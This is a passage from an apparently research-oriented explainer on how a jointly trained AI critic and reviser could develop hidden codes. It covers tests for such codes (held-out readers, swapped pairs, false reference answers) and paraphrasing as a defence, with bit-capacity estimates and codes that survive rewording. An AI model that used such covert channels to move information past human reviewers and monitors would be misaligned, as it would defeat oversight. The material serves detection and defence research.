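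Freezing the listener reduced the three largest gaps by between a third and a half. In the first row, the remaining gap may exist because the frozen listener was better at the game than people were. It had already beaten people by 8 points when that speaker had trained with a different listener. But it had shown no such advantage with the speakers in the second and third rows. When the speaker in the third row had trained with a different listener, the frozen listener and people each succeeded 81% of the time. After that speaker trained with the frozen listener, the listener gained 12 points and people gained 5. The speaker had therefore learned something that helped this listener more than it helped people, although the experiment doesn't identify what.

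A frozen listener doesn't guarantee natural text either. Stöpler and colleagues trained a speaker to summarise passages for a frozen question-answering model. When they penalised length, the summaries became telegraphic and dropped function words, though this change is visible to a reader.

Freezing the reviser also affects how one can measure the channel. The natural outside reader for a jointly trained pair is the reviser before training. If the reviser was frozen, the outside reader and the reviser are the same model, so the steganographic gap is zero no matter how thoroughly the critic exploits the reviser's tendencies. Detecting this exploitation requires a different reader.

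### Rotating several revisers during training

The critic can train with several revisers, using a different one on each problem. If the revisers are frozen, a phrase can increase the critic's reward only to the extent that their average reading of it favors one answer. Suppose two revisers treat "check carefully" as meaning odd 55% of the time and two others treat it as meaning even 55% of the time. These biases cancel, so the critic gains no reward by linking the phrase to the answer. Hou and colleagues trained their hint writer similarly, with rewards from three fixed models.

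This doesn't remove habits that all the revisers share, and models from the same family probably share many. The critic may also recognise a reviser from the style of its draft and learn to exploit each one separately. Having another model write all the drafts would make that harder.

If the revisers are learning too, rotation may only delay a code. If the same four revisers each get a quarter of the updates and the critic starts at a = 0.55, the critic's gradient is zero at first because the revisers' leans cancel. But every reviser has a gradient of 0.10 towards the critic's habit, including the two that start out leaning the other way. As the revisers move towards that habit, the critic's gradient grows. All four revisers share the complete code after about 44 updates, compared with 13 for a single pair that starts with both habits at 0.55.

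The experimental evidence on rotation comes from a card game. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained a population of agents so that they would cooperate well with strangers, but the agents didn't play well with partners from other training runs.

In hindsight, they found this unsurprising. In a simpler game, two players each pull one of ten identical levers and earn a point if they choose the same one. A population that trains together can settle on the third lever and always succeed, while another settles on the seventh. Each population has replaced conventions that work for only one pair with one that works for all its members. A group of revisers that all learn from the same critic could also settle on a shared convention.

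### Testing with a held-out reviser

A held-out reviser didn't take part in the critic's training, so it couldn't have learned a code from that critic. If the critiques help it as much as they help the reviser trained with the critic, they probably work through their ordinary meaning or through habits the two revisers share. If they help it much less than they help that reviser, something in them may be specific to the original pairing.

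Xie and colleagues tested their critic with a different reviser after training. The original reviser was frozen, so the test can detect only whether the critic had learned to exploit that reviser's habits. The critic and original reviser both started as Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model with 32 billion parameters. The new reviser was GPT-4o, a stronger model that was not involved in training. The table shows the percentage of problems solved after one round of feedback.

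| Reviser and benchmark | No critique | Untrained critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeContests | 7.88 | 8.36 | 11.76 |
| GPT-4o, CodeContests | 20.61 | 20.24 | 23.03 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 30.54 | 32.14 | 33.21 |
| GPT-4o, LiveCodeBench | 32.32 | 35.36 | 33.39 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, MBPP+ | 77.83 | 77.83 | 78.84 |
| GPT-4o, MBPP+ | 77.67 | 76.67 | 77.83 |

The untrained critic is the more useful baseline, because comparing it with the trained one isolates the effect of training. On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, the critic's partner, Qwen2.5-Coder, scored 3.40 points higher with the trained critic's feedback than with the untrained critic's, and GPT-4o scored 2.79 points higher. About four-fifths of the benefit carried over to GPT-4o, which would be surprising if the critic had mainly learned to exploit quirks of Qwen2.5-Coder.

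The transfer was weaker on other benchmarks. On MBPP+, a set of basic programming tasks, the trained critic helped both revisers more than the untrained one did, but GPT-4o solved hardly more problems with its feedback than with none. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, training the critic raised the partner's score by 1.07 points but lowered GPT-4o's by 1.97.

The LiveCodeBench result could have arisen because the feedback depended on the partner's quirks, but it could also be chance. The percentages fit a set of 112 problems run five times each, in which case a difference of two percentage points is about two problems. The advice itself may also explain the result. In one published example, the trained critic tells the reviser to check every possible substring with nested loops, which is simple but slow. On LiveCodeBench, 16.61% of the programs that Qwen2.5-Coder revised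 with the trained critic's feedback ran out of time, compared with 10.54% of its first drafts. A stronger programmer might lose more by following such advice, even if the feedback contained no hidden code.

This ambiguity affects any test that changes only the reviser. A weaker reviser may fail to carry out good advice, and a stronger one may not need it. A held-out reviser from the same family may share the habits that the critic exploits, in which case the critiques transfer well even though part of their effect would be lost on a person.

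Kim and colleagues tested three critics with the same reviser, so differences in reviser ability couldn't affect the comparison. The reviser gained most from the critic tailored to it. A private code was already a poor explanation, because the revisers were frozen and the final scores came from writing done without a critique. The task was also open-ended writing, so there was no single correct answer to encode. Most of the benefit didn't depend on tailoring, since gpt-oss-120B, a much larger critic with no special training, led to a gain of 3.08 points, compared with 3.63 for the tailored critic.

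One example shows how honest advice can suit one reviser better than another. The task was to revise a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shaped its characters and conflict. An 8-billion-parameter critic suggested a few local changes, such as adding a former rival, and the reviser made most of them. A 32-billion-parameter critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending. A judge model preferred the larger critic's feedback but scored the reviser's adherence to it at 3.50 out of 10, compared with 8.75 for the smaller critic's feedback.

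The experiment still can't rule out that the critic exploits the reviser's habits. The critic tailored to a small Llama model did worst, but that could be because the Llama model is smaller than the target reviser or because it comes from a different family. The experiment also didn't test the critics on the other two revisers, so the critic tailored to the target reviser may have been the best of the three regardless of which model read its feedback.

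Kim and colleagues' test of shuffling critiques between drafts rules out one simple form of exploitation, in which the trained critic's style prompts the reviser to work harder regardless of what the feedback says. The shuffled critiques kept that style, but drafts improved less with them than with no critique at all. Their irrelevant advice may have done some harm, which could hide a small benefit from style.

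### Swapping revisers between trained pairs

One can separate a shared convention from ability by training two critic-reviser pairs independently and then swapping their revisers. Researchers who study cooperative games already use this comparison, which Hu and colleagues called "cross-play". They used it as an easy test of whether agents could cooperate with people they had never met. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) credits Hu and colleagues' paper with introducing the wider problem of zero-shot coordination, where independently trained agents must cooperate without practising together.

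Their main experiment used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give each other hints about colour or number. Agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 with agents from other training runs.

The agents had given ordinary hints private meanings. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Someone who knew only the rules would have seen a normal hint about colour.

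The same test for critics might produce the following invented scores. Each score is the percentage of problems solved, and all four combinations use the same problems and drafts.

| | Reviser A | Reviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 80 | 62 |
| Critic B | 60 | 78 |

Critic A's feedback helps reviser B much less than it helps reviser A. Weakness in reviser B doesn't explain the gap, because reviser B reaches 78% with critic B, nearly as high as reviser A with critic A. For the same reason, critic B can't be much worse than critic A. Scores drop only when a critic is paired with the other pair's reviser.

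Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the standard calculation, which averages the two mixed pairings and subtracts the result from the average for the original pairs:

gap = (80 + 78)/2 − (62 + 60)/2 = 79 − 61 = 18 points

Each critic and each reviser appears once in each average. If the score is just the sum of the critic's quality, the reviser's ability and a bonus for familiar partners, subtracting one average from the other cancels quality and ability and leaves the bonus. Suppose instead that critic B had scored 78 with reviser A and 60 with reviser B, and critic A's scores were unchanged. Both averages would be 70 and the gap would be zero, because reviser B would be 18 points weaker than reviser A with either critic.

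The pairs should still be about equally able, because the effects of critique quality and reviser ability don't always add. Kim and colleagues found that larger revisers gained more from the same critique. Suppose a good critic and an able reviser together gain 30 points, and any other combination gains 10. If one of two pairs has both the good critic and the able reviser, the original pairs gain 20 points on average and the swapped pairs gain 10, even though neither pair uses a covert code.

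Even when the two revisers are equally able, swapping them can lower scores because each critic has honestly tailored its advice to its own reviser. If critic A has learned to give short, local advice because reviser A handles it well, and pair B has come to prefer detailed plans, swapping will lower both scores. Training both pairs from the same models, on the same problems and with the same settings makes such differences less likely, but they could still arise by chance.

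A large enough drop in accuracy after a swap can help distinguish a covert code from sound advice in an unfamiliar style. Suppose two pairs have learned opposite codes for odd and even answers, so that "check carefully" sends a swapped reviser to the wrong answer. On problems where the reviser was undecided between an odd and an even answer, its success rate would fall from 100% with its own critic to 0% with the other, well below the 50% it would get by guessing. Sound advice in an unfamiliar style should rarely do worse than no advice. But bad advice can, as when the untrained critic in Xie and colleagues' experiment lowered GPT-4o's score on two of the three benchmarks.

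Hu and colleagues also used the idea behind swapping to prevent private conventions. In their "other-play" method, two Hanabi players train on the same game with the colours relabelled at random, so neither can rely on a colour having a private meaning. This raised the average score with unfamiliar partners from 2.52 to 15.32 and left the score with familiar ones almost unchanged.

A similar step for multiple-choice questions could be to show the critic and the reviser the options in different random orders, which would make a code for the position of the right option useless. A code for odd and even numbers would still work, because the numbers can't be relabelled without changing the problem. Some Hanabi conventions still worked for a similar reason. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which relabelling the colours doesn't affect.

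### When both pairs learn the same code

Swapping revisers does not reveal the covert channel if both pairs have learned the same code. Each reviser can then decode the other critic's signals, so all four scores are high and the gap between original and swapped pairs is zero, even though a person would miss those signals.

The two-answer code has two versions, since "check carefully" can mean odd or even. If each pair is equally likely to learn either version, two pairs will agree half the time. Training more pairs helps, because five pairs will all agree only one time in 16. But the starting model may make one version more likely. If each pair has a 90% chance of learning that version, all five will agree 59% of the time, so adding more pairs from the same starting model is an inefficient way to find the code.

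Something like this may have happened in Hanabi. One agent that had learned by playing with its own partner scored 23.99 with that partner and 20.99 with agents that differed only in the random seed used for training. It averaged only 9.15 with 20 people from a board game club, although swapping among the agents would have suggested that most of its play was widely understandable.

The people were less skilled than the agents, which must explain part of the drop. It doesn't explain all of it, because the same people averaged 15.75 with an agent trained by other-play. The first agent and its near-copies apparently shared conventions that people didn't know.

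Wolski and colleagues tested whether agents that differ only in their random seed are too similar for swapping them to be a fair test. They trained 176 agents for another cooperative game, using 22 versions of the other-play method that differed in details such as network design and learning rate schedule. They discarded the 11 versions whose agents played poorly even with their own partners, because a low score after swapping would then be weak evidence of mismatched conventions. The remaining agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from a different one, so varying these details revealed no extra failures.

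That result is encouraging for anyone who wants an easy test, but other-play already discourages arbitrary conventions, which ordinary joint training of a critic and a reviser doesn't do. The game-playing agents also started from random weights, whereas critics and revisers start from language models that already share many associations.

Wolski and colleagues also point out that scores between agents from different runs tend to cluster instead of spreading evenly around an average, as one would expect if some runs learn compatible conventions and others don't. This point carries over more easily to critics and revisers. Testing only two critic-reviser pairs could mislead in either direction, so the scores of individual pairings are worth reporting alongside the average.

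### Hidden signals between models with a common start

Research on "subliminal learning" gives another reason to worry about pairs that start from the same model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues. The experimenters tell a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

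In the follow-up experiments with open models, the teacher and student started as the same model and differed only in the teacher's instruction. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) warns that such data can look harmless to anyone who inspects its meaning yet still change the student's behavior.

Subliminal learning differs from a covert answer channel because it passes on one lasting preference, while a critic would have to convey a different answer for each problem. The student also learns by imitating the teacher's text, whereas a reviser usually trains on its own revisions. Freezing the reviser would completely block subliminal learning, which requires the student's weights to change.

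The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. The effect was strongest when this set was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one case, a student trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves named the wolf 50.4% of the time when tested with the same system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) as in training, but only 12.9% of the time with an empty one.

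A reviser that shares a starting model with the trained pair might pick up signals that other readers would miss, so a held-out reviser from a different model family is a useful addition to swaps between similar pairs. If a code depends on the exact instructions that surrounded the critique in training, a tester who rewrites those instructions could accidentally disable the code and wrongly conclude that the pair never had one.

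## Does paraphrasing the critique break the channel?

The paraphrase defence leaves the critic and reviser unchanged. A third model rewrites the critique before the reviser reads it, keeping the meaning but changing the words. If a critic signals odd answers with "check carefully" and even ones with "look again", and the third model turns both into "double-check this", the wording no longer reveals whether the answer is odd or even.

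### How the defence works

The critic writes its critique as usual. The paraphraser then rewrites it, with access to the problem and the draft if it needs them to understand phrases like "your second count". The reviser sees only the rewritten version.

A paraphraser might turn the critique "Both counts are right, but check carefully whether the groups have members in common" into "The two counts are correct. See if any number belongs to both groups." The paraphrase still conveys that the counts are right and that the groups may overlap. But the wording, sentence length and punctuation now come from the paraphraser, so a code that relied on them is gone.

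Paraphrasing works only if the paraphraser doesn't reproduce the code. It could do so by accident, particularly if it comes from the same starting model as the critic and shares the associations that gave rise to the code. A weaker model is less likely to notice and reproduce a subtle pattern. For this reason, Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, mostly used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase text by the stronger GPT-4.

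A paraphraser could also learn to carry the code if its reward depended on the revised answer, because it would have the same incentive as the critic to pass the answer on. Its weights should therefore stay fixed, or it should train on a separate goal. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) makes a similar argument about a model that translates another model's hard-to-read reasoning into plain text. Keeping the translator out of the main training removes most of the pressure on it to hide things, although the reasoning model could still deceive it. A paraphraser for critiques shouldn't see the reference answer either, since it might leak the answer on its own.

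### Paraphrasing in training and at evaluation

A researcher can add the paraphraser after training, which leaves the critic and reviser unchanged, to measure how much less useful the critiques become when their wording changes. The paraphraser can also rewrite every critique during training, which changes what the pair can learn because the critic earns reward only for what remains after paraphrasing.

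The two-answer model shows the effect. Let s be the share of critiques in which the reviser can still tell which phrase the critic chose. In the rest, the paraphraser's wording is random. The success rate becomes:

S = 1/2 + s(2a − 1)(2b − 1)/2

With s = 1, this formula reduces to the earlier one. With s = 0, the reviser is right half the time whatever the critic does, and neither model has a gradient towards a code. With s = 0.5, both gradients are half as steep as with s = 1. Starting from a = b = 0.55, the pair then needs 25 updates instead of 13 to complete the code, and the reviser is right at most 75% of the time.

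Slowing a code down can be enough to prevent it if training also penalises drift from the starting models. The condition for a small correlation to grow becomes:

s(1 − h)(2k − 1) > 2β

In the earlier example, honest diagnosis solved 80% of problems (h), the critic guessed correctly 90% of the time (k) and the drift penalty β was 0.05. The left side of the inequality was 0.16 and the right side was 0.10, so the code grew. A paraphraser that hides the critic's choice half the time reduces the left side to 0.08, which is below 0.10, so the code fades.

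Changing every word doesn't guarantee a low s. Suppose the paraphraser always turns "check carefully" into "look closely" and "look again" into "take another look". If a researcher adds it only at evaluation, the reviser may not recognise the new phrases, and its success rate could fall back to 50%, which would make the defence seem to work. But if the paraphraser had been present throughout training, the reviser would have learned the new phrases, and the code would have formed as quickly as without a defence. To remove the code, the paraphraser has to merge different wordings into one or choose between them at random.

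A critic can also get a signal through an imperfect paraphraser by repeating it. Suppose 15 small choices of wording all encode the same bit, and after paraphrasing each still indicates the correct value 60% of the time. If the errors are independent, a reviser that takes the majority value will be right 79% of the time. Training against one fixed paraphraser rewards any signal that survives that paraphraser, so a later test should use a different one.

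### How many bits get through

When Roger and Greenblatt studied paraphrasing as a defence in 2023, they had no model known to hide information in its reasoning. Earlier work had found that language models solving mathematics problems were not sensitive to the exact wording of their own reasoning, which suggested that they weren't using a code. So the researchers built the strongest encoders they could, using programs that could call language models as often as necessary, and measured how much information survived paraphrasing. A defence that stopped these encoders would presumably also stop a language model working alone.

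In each test, the encoder answered a question while hiding a random string of bits in its answer. The paraphraser rewrote the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the string. A judge model scored the answer before and after rewriting, because an encoder could otherwise hide many bits by writing nonsense, and a paraphraser could remove them all by deleting the text. The researchers tested six encoders on 256 general instructions and 254 mathematics questions.

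Some encoders hid several bits per answer without noticeably lowering its quality. Paraphrasing almost always reduced this to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte (roughly 1,000 characters of English). Only the encoders that damaged their answers most got more than 1 bit through. But in a further test that penalised suspicious-looking answers, one encoder still got an average of 2 bits through by replacing the answers that would have been caught, without learning anything new.

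A longer critique can therefore carry more bits. The table applies the rate of 3 bits per 1,000 characters to critiques of several lengths, assuming four characters per token and six per word. Two of the lengths come from ICRL's critic and one from a larger outside critic that Lin and colleagues tested. The longest, 1,000 words, is the limit for the critic in the writing system that *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes.

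| Critique | Approximate characters | Bits that might survive |
|---|---|---|
| ICRL's critic, household tasks | 230 | 0.7 |
| ICRL's critic, online shop | 380 | 1.1 |
| A critique of 150 words | 900 | 2.7 |
| Outside critic, online shop | 3,900 | 12 |
| Limit in *Artificial Organisations* | 6,000 | 18 |

A paraphrased critique of 150 words could still carry the 1 bit needed to choose between 66 and 67, or the 2 bits needed to answer a four-way multiple-choice question. It could not carry the 4 bits needed by a reviser whose programs pass one time in sixteen, or the 10 bits needed for a whole number up to 999. A critique of 1,000 words could carry the whole number but not the 100 bits needed for the fifty-line program. On this estimate, paraphrasing protects best when critiques are short and the reviser has little idea of the answer.

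The estimate of 3 bits per kilobyte can mislead because it is an average. Roger and Greenblatt calculated it from how often the decoder recovered the entire hidden string, and counted every other attempt as a complete failure. A 30-bit string that arrives intact 8% of the time therefore counts as about 2 bits. But a critic that sent an entire number this way would raise a blind guesser's success rate from 0.1% to about 8%. Under the rule that each bit at most doubles the success rate, 2 bits would raise it to only 0.4%, but that rule is based on the number of different messages the critic can send, not the average amount of information that gets through.

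Joint training also reverses an assumption behind the figure of 3 bits per kilobyte. In Roger and Greenblatt's tests, the paraphraser "plays second", because they expected developers to train it after fixing the weights of the suspected model. They therefore left out encoders that exploited weaknesses a trained paraphraser could learn to fix. A critic that trains with a fixed paraphraser in place adapts second and can find those weaknesses, so the figure is more relevant to a finished critic than to one that is still learning. The figure also comes from 2023 models, and Roger and Greenblatt warn that a larger gap in ability between writer and paraphraser could make paraphrasing reduce quality too much.

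### Codes in the meaning

Anwar and colleagues tested paraphrasing on six secret codes that they planted in summaries of loan applications. Each code let a decoder learn from the summary whether the applicant was English or Welsh, which determined the correct decision in this artificial dataset. The applicant's finances alone predicted the correct decision only about 70% of the time.

Two of the codes used formatting, two used wording or grammar, and two used the meaning of the summary. The researchers trained a language model to write and read each code, then had the original version of that model paraphrase 1,000 new summaries per code. In an ordinary prompt, they asked it to keep all the details, and in a more aggressive one, they asked it to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure while preserving the meaning. The table shows how often the decoder made the correct decision.

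| What carried the code | Original | Ordinary paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper- or lower-case headings | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive voice | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary, or invented gaps in the application | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

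The ordinary paraphraser fully removed only the code based on active and passive voice. It left the headings alone, even though changing them would have been easy. It mostly rearranged existing phrases, which was probably too light a rewrite to remove the other codes.

The aggressive paraphraser worked much better against codes based on formatting and wording, but it hardly affected those based on meaning. Anwar and colleagues point out that a paraphraser that perfectly preserves meaning must also preserve any code the meaning carries.

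A critic has similar choices. Suppose a draft contains two real errors, and the critic honestly reports one when the answer is odd and the other when it is even. A paraphraser can reword the objection, but it can't replace one error with the other without changing the meaning. This may help explain why the hidden communication in Mathew and colleagues' experiments persisted through paraphrasing, since their models' texts were often related in meaning to the hidden information. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) also found that patterns above the level of wording can survive ordinary paraphrase, and that a paraphraser told what to look for removes much of the signal that remains.

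A fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the code is gone. The 38% in the table is below the 50% expected from guessing, so a decoder that reversed its decisions would have been right 62% of the time. The decoders had learned only from the original summaries, whereas a reviser that trains on paraphrased critiques could learn to use whatever part of the code survives the paraphrasing.

On the other hand, the planted codes were unusually clear. The researchers taught them with examples and kept only summaries that carried them correctly. A code that emerges from reinforcement learning might be less consistent and easier to disrupt. Loan summaries also leave more room for emphasis and interpretation than a critique of a short calculation, which may have only one error to discuss.

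### Translating the code instead of removing it

A paraphraser can also be useful if it makes the hidden information readable. Anwar and colleagues trained one to do this on the coin-flip task, using text from their model with four code words. They rewarded the paraphraser for reducing the steganographic gap and penalised it if its rewrite changed the answer given by the model that knew the code. Deleting the code words would have lowered its reward, so it had to make their meaning clear to the outside reader.

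The trained paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap. The outside reader gained much more from the rewritten text than from the original, while the model that could decode the critiques gained about as much as before. A paraphraser trained without a reward for reducing the gap didn't have this effect.

Applying this method to a critic would turn a covert channel into open leakage. "Check carefully whether the groups have members in common" might become "The answer is odd. See if the groups have members in common." The reviser would still get the answer's parity, but a person or a leak check could see it too. Training such a paraphraser requires an outside reader for comparison and a reviser that already uses the code. The training also rewards any rewriting that helps the outside reader, so the paraphraser might add its own explanations instead of translating what the critic wrote.

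### What rewriting does to honest feedback

The aggressive paraphraser also damaged content it was supposed to preserve. A judge model compared 600 pairs of summaries for each paraphraser and found damage in 3% of the ordinary paraphrases and 16% of the aggressive ones. For the code based on "employment" and "job", the aggressive paraphraser's damage rate was 24%.

Some of the errors were small, such as "more than $11,000" in place of $11,457. Others were serious. In one summary, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount, and in another, 12 years became "a decade and a half".

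To see whether this mattered, Anwar and colleagues paraphrased 2,000 summaries that contained no code and gave them to a decoder trained on ordinary summaries. The aggressive paraphraser lowered the decoder's overall accuracy only from 69% to 66%. But accuracy on applications it should have rejected fell from 67% to 59%, while accuracy on those it should have accepted rose from 71% to 74%. Vague wording had removed some of the negative information. Similarly, if a paraphraser changes "this step is wrong" to "this step may need another look", the reviser could keep more of its mistakes but also spoil fewer correct drafts, so its average score might hardly change.

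Critiques are particularly easy to damage by paraphrasing because they often depend on exact details. For example, a critique might say, "Line 14 uses < where it needs <=, so the loop skips the last item." If the paraphraser writes "the loop's condition is slightly off", the reviser has to find the error again. If the paraphraser changes the line number or reverses the inequality, the reviser may break a correct part of the program. In mathematics, replacing an expression with a description can remove the one symbol the reviser needs.

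Roger and Greenblatt anticipated this kind of difficulty for code. A paraphraser might identify the order of two function calls as a possible hidden message but be unable to determine whether they can be swapped safely. A weaker paraphraser is easier to trust not to carry a hidden message, but it is also more likely to make this sort of mistake. In their tests, which included no programming, paraphrasing hardly affected the quality of mathematical reasoning but lowered scores on general instructions by 8%.

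One solution is to copy line numbers, quoted code and mathematical expressions unchanged and paraphrase only the sentences around them. A program can check that each quotation occurs in the draft. This preserves the diagnosis, but the critic could also use the copied material to send a covert signal, because it reaches the reviser intact. If the critic can quote any one of 50 lines, its choice could carry up to 5.6 bits. A critic that quotes an irrelevant line gives up a useful diagnosis, which limits the signal. If only two lines contain errors, the choice between them carries up to 1 bit.

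A standard form would give the critic less room to hide an answer in its wording. The critic could name a line, pick one of ten types of error and add a short explanation for the paraphraser to rewrite. But if nothing checks that the first two entries are correct, they still allow 500 combinations for a 50-line program, enough to carry about 9 bits. The form works better if a judge can reject a report that names the wrong line or type of error.

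The paraphraser can also improve the feedback, which complicates any measurement. If it sees the problem and the draft, it might find the error on its own and add it to the critique. Roger and Greenblatt checked for a version of this effect on mathematics questions. GPT-3.5 kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage when it paraphrased GPT-4's reasoning, but did worse when it wrote new reasoning with only GPT-4's final answer as a hint. GPT-3.5 was therefore using GPT-4's reasoning, not just solving the problems again. This would be harder to show with a stronger paraphraser.

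### Separating a code from ordinary damage

If a reviser does worse with paraphrased critiques, either the paraphraser removed a code or it damaged honest advice. Research on hidden reasoning in single models faces the same ambiguity. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* reported that training on paraphrased versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning did not degrade performance. It presented this as some evidence that the wording contained no hidden information.

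Anwar and colleagues object that a result like this would also be expected if a code had survived the paraphrasing. A drop in performance would have been ambiguous too, because lost content might have caused it. A reader who commented on *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* suggested paraphrasing the reasoning while the model is still using it, and noted that an exploratory attempt had gone badly. That version is closer to paraphrasing critiques as a defence, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

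Comparing the trained critic with its version from before joint training partly corrects for the damage paraphrasing does to honest feedback. The earlier version can't have developed a code with the reviser, so the gain it loses under paraphrasing is a rough estimate of that damage. In this invented example, a critic's gain is the number of percentage points by which its feedback raises the reviser's success rate compared with no feedback.

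| Critic | Gain with original critiques | Gain with paraphrased critiques | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 12 points | 7 points | 5 points |
| Untrained | 5 points | 4 points | 1 point |

excess loss = (12 − 7) − (5 − 4) = 4 points

If paraphrasing does the same ordinary damage to both critics' critiques, the remaining 4 points come from something in the trained critic's wording that the reviser could use. That could be a code, but several less worrying explanations would also fit the result.

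The trained critic may have lost more because its gain was larger to begin with. Paraphrasing removed a fifth of the untrained critic's gain. A fifth of the trained critic's gain would be 2.4 points, which would leave an excess loss of 2.6 points instead of 4. Even this adjustment could be too small if training taught the critic to give line numbers and exact expressions instead of general advice, because its feedback would then be more useful but also easier to damage.

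The trained critic may also have tailored its advice to what this reviser can carry out, as Kim and colleagues intended their critics to do. A paraphraser might turn a plain instruction into an abstract remark that a person understands just as well but this reviser does not. The reviser may have become so used to the trained critic's style that it performs worse with any other wording. Neither effect requires the critic's wording to carry information about the answer.

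Open leakage could produce the same pattern. If the trained critic sometimes writes "the total should be just under 68" and the paraphraser turns this into "the total should be lower", the reviser loses an openly stated hint. Removing critiques with open leaks before the comparison would help, although leak checks miss some of them.

Finally, the 4-point excess loss could be due to chance. Suppose the test uses 250 problems and, with each critic, paraphrasing changes the reviser's result on 15% of them, from success to failure or the reverse. If the two losses vary independently, the standard error of the excess loss is about 3.5 points. With 1,000 problems it falls to about 1.7 points, so an excess of 4 points would be a little over twice the standard error. Paraphrasing each critique several times would also show how much the result depends on one unlucky paraphrase.

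A small excess loss is also hard to interpret. A critic could signal the answer by choosing which real error to mention, and careful paraphrasing would remove almost none of that signal. The calculation can therefore detect a code in the wording, but it would include the effect of a code in the meaning in the 7 points that survive paraphrasing.

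## How could a trained pair be tested for a hidden channel?

The procedure below is a proposal. Researchers have used several of its parts on tutors, other communicating models and explanations, but no one appears to have published results from running the whole procedure on a jointly trained critic and reviser.

The tester needs the trained critic and reviser, copies of both from before joint training, and at least one capable model from another family. The earlier reviser and the model from the other family serve as outside readers. Anwar and colleagues list three conditions for comparing readers this way. The tester must be able to replay the same message to each reader, score the responses without real-world consequences, and observe the message's effect within the test. Critiques of mathematics problems and of programs that run in a sandbox meet all three.

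### Giving the critic a false answer

The central test changes the critic's reference answer and keeps the problem and the draft fixed:

1. Choose a problem, a wrong draft and a plausible false answer. In the counting problem, the draft gives 83, the correct answer is 67, and the false answer could be 66.
2. Have the critic write several critiques with 67 as its reference answer and several with 66.
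3. Give each critique, with the problem and the draft, to the trained reviser and to every outside reader, using the same prompt.
4. Count how often each reader's revision gives 66.

The pull of the false answer on a reader is then:

pull = share of revisions giving 66 when the critic holds 66 − share giving 66 when the critic holds 67

The draft should be wrong under both reference answers, so that the critic has the same reason to reject it each time. Otherwise the verdict alone could change the revision. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a model that was told its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. A reviser that moves away from 67 may therefore just be reacting to criticism, and only a move to 66 suggests that it received the false answer.

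The tester chooses the reference answer, so the problem no longer determines it. An outside reader who solves the problem gets 67, and can learn only from the critique that the critic was given 66. This avoids the earlier difficulty with mutual information.

These invented results come from many problems of this kind:

| Reader | Gives the false answer when the critic holds the true one | Gives it when the critic holds the false one | Pull |
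|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reviser | 10% | 55% | 45 points |
| Reviser before joint training | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Model from another family | 11% | 25% | 14 points |

If all three readers had moved equally far, the critic would have been either leaking the answer openly or making an argument anyone could follow. But neither explains about 30 points of the trained reviser's shift.

If no reader had changed its answer, the pair might have no channel, or the critic might have detected that 66 was wrong and ignored it. The critic is less likely to detect the test if it uses wrong answers that the reviser often produces by itself. The tester can also plant a simple code in a copy of the pair and check that the procedure finds it. If it doesn't, a negative result for the original pair is only weak evidence that the pair has no channel.

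For programming problems, the false answer could be a reference program that handles one case differently. The tester would then run the revised program to see how it handles that case.

### When honest reasoning leads to the false answer

A critic whose answer is 66 may look for an error that would explain it. It might write, "The groups share the multiples of 6, and there are 17 of them." The correct count is 16, but a reader who accepts 17 will compute 83 − 17 = 66 and reach the false answer by ordinary reasoning.

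The trained reviser may accept such claims more readily than an outside reader. Its critic had the correct answer throughout training, so trusting the critic usually worked. An outside reader has no such experience and may recount the multiples. The reviser would then change its answer to 66 and the outside reader would not, even though the pair has no code.

To control for the visible argument, the tester compares critiques that make the same one. The tester samples many critiques written with each reference answer. A judge who doesn't know which answer the critic held then pairs critiques that name the same error, make the same claims and give the same advice. The critic could write "Both counts are right, but check whether the groups have members in common" with either answer. A critique that makes the claim about 17 multiples would probably have no match among those written with 67, so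 the tester would exclude it.

Suppose the pull on these matched critiques is 20 points for the trained reviser and 1 point for the outside readers. The visible reasoning can't explain the 20 points, because it is the same in both conditions. If the reviser's pull had also fallen to about 1 point, honest reasoning from the false answer would better explain the original result.

Matching removes any code that works through the argument itself, because the judge will not pair critiques that signal different answers by mentioning different errors. To look for that kind of code, the tester has to use all the critiques and make the outside readers as trusting and as practised as the reviser, for example by training them to revise with feedback from a different answer-holding critic. Anwar and colleagues likewise recommend fine-tuning to bring out a reader's full ability.

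### What outside readers can guess from the critique

A simpler check is to show outside readers only the critique and ask them which answer the critic held. If they can usually tell, the information is available to anyone who reads the critique, even if the critic worded it politely.

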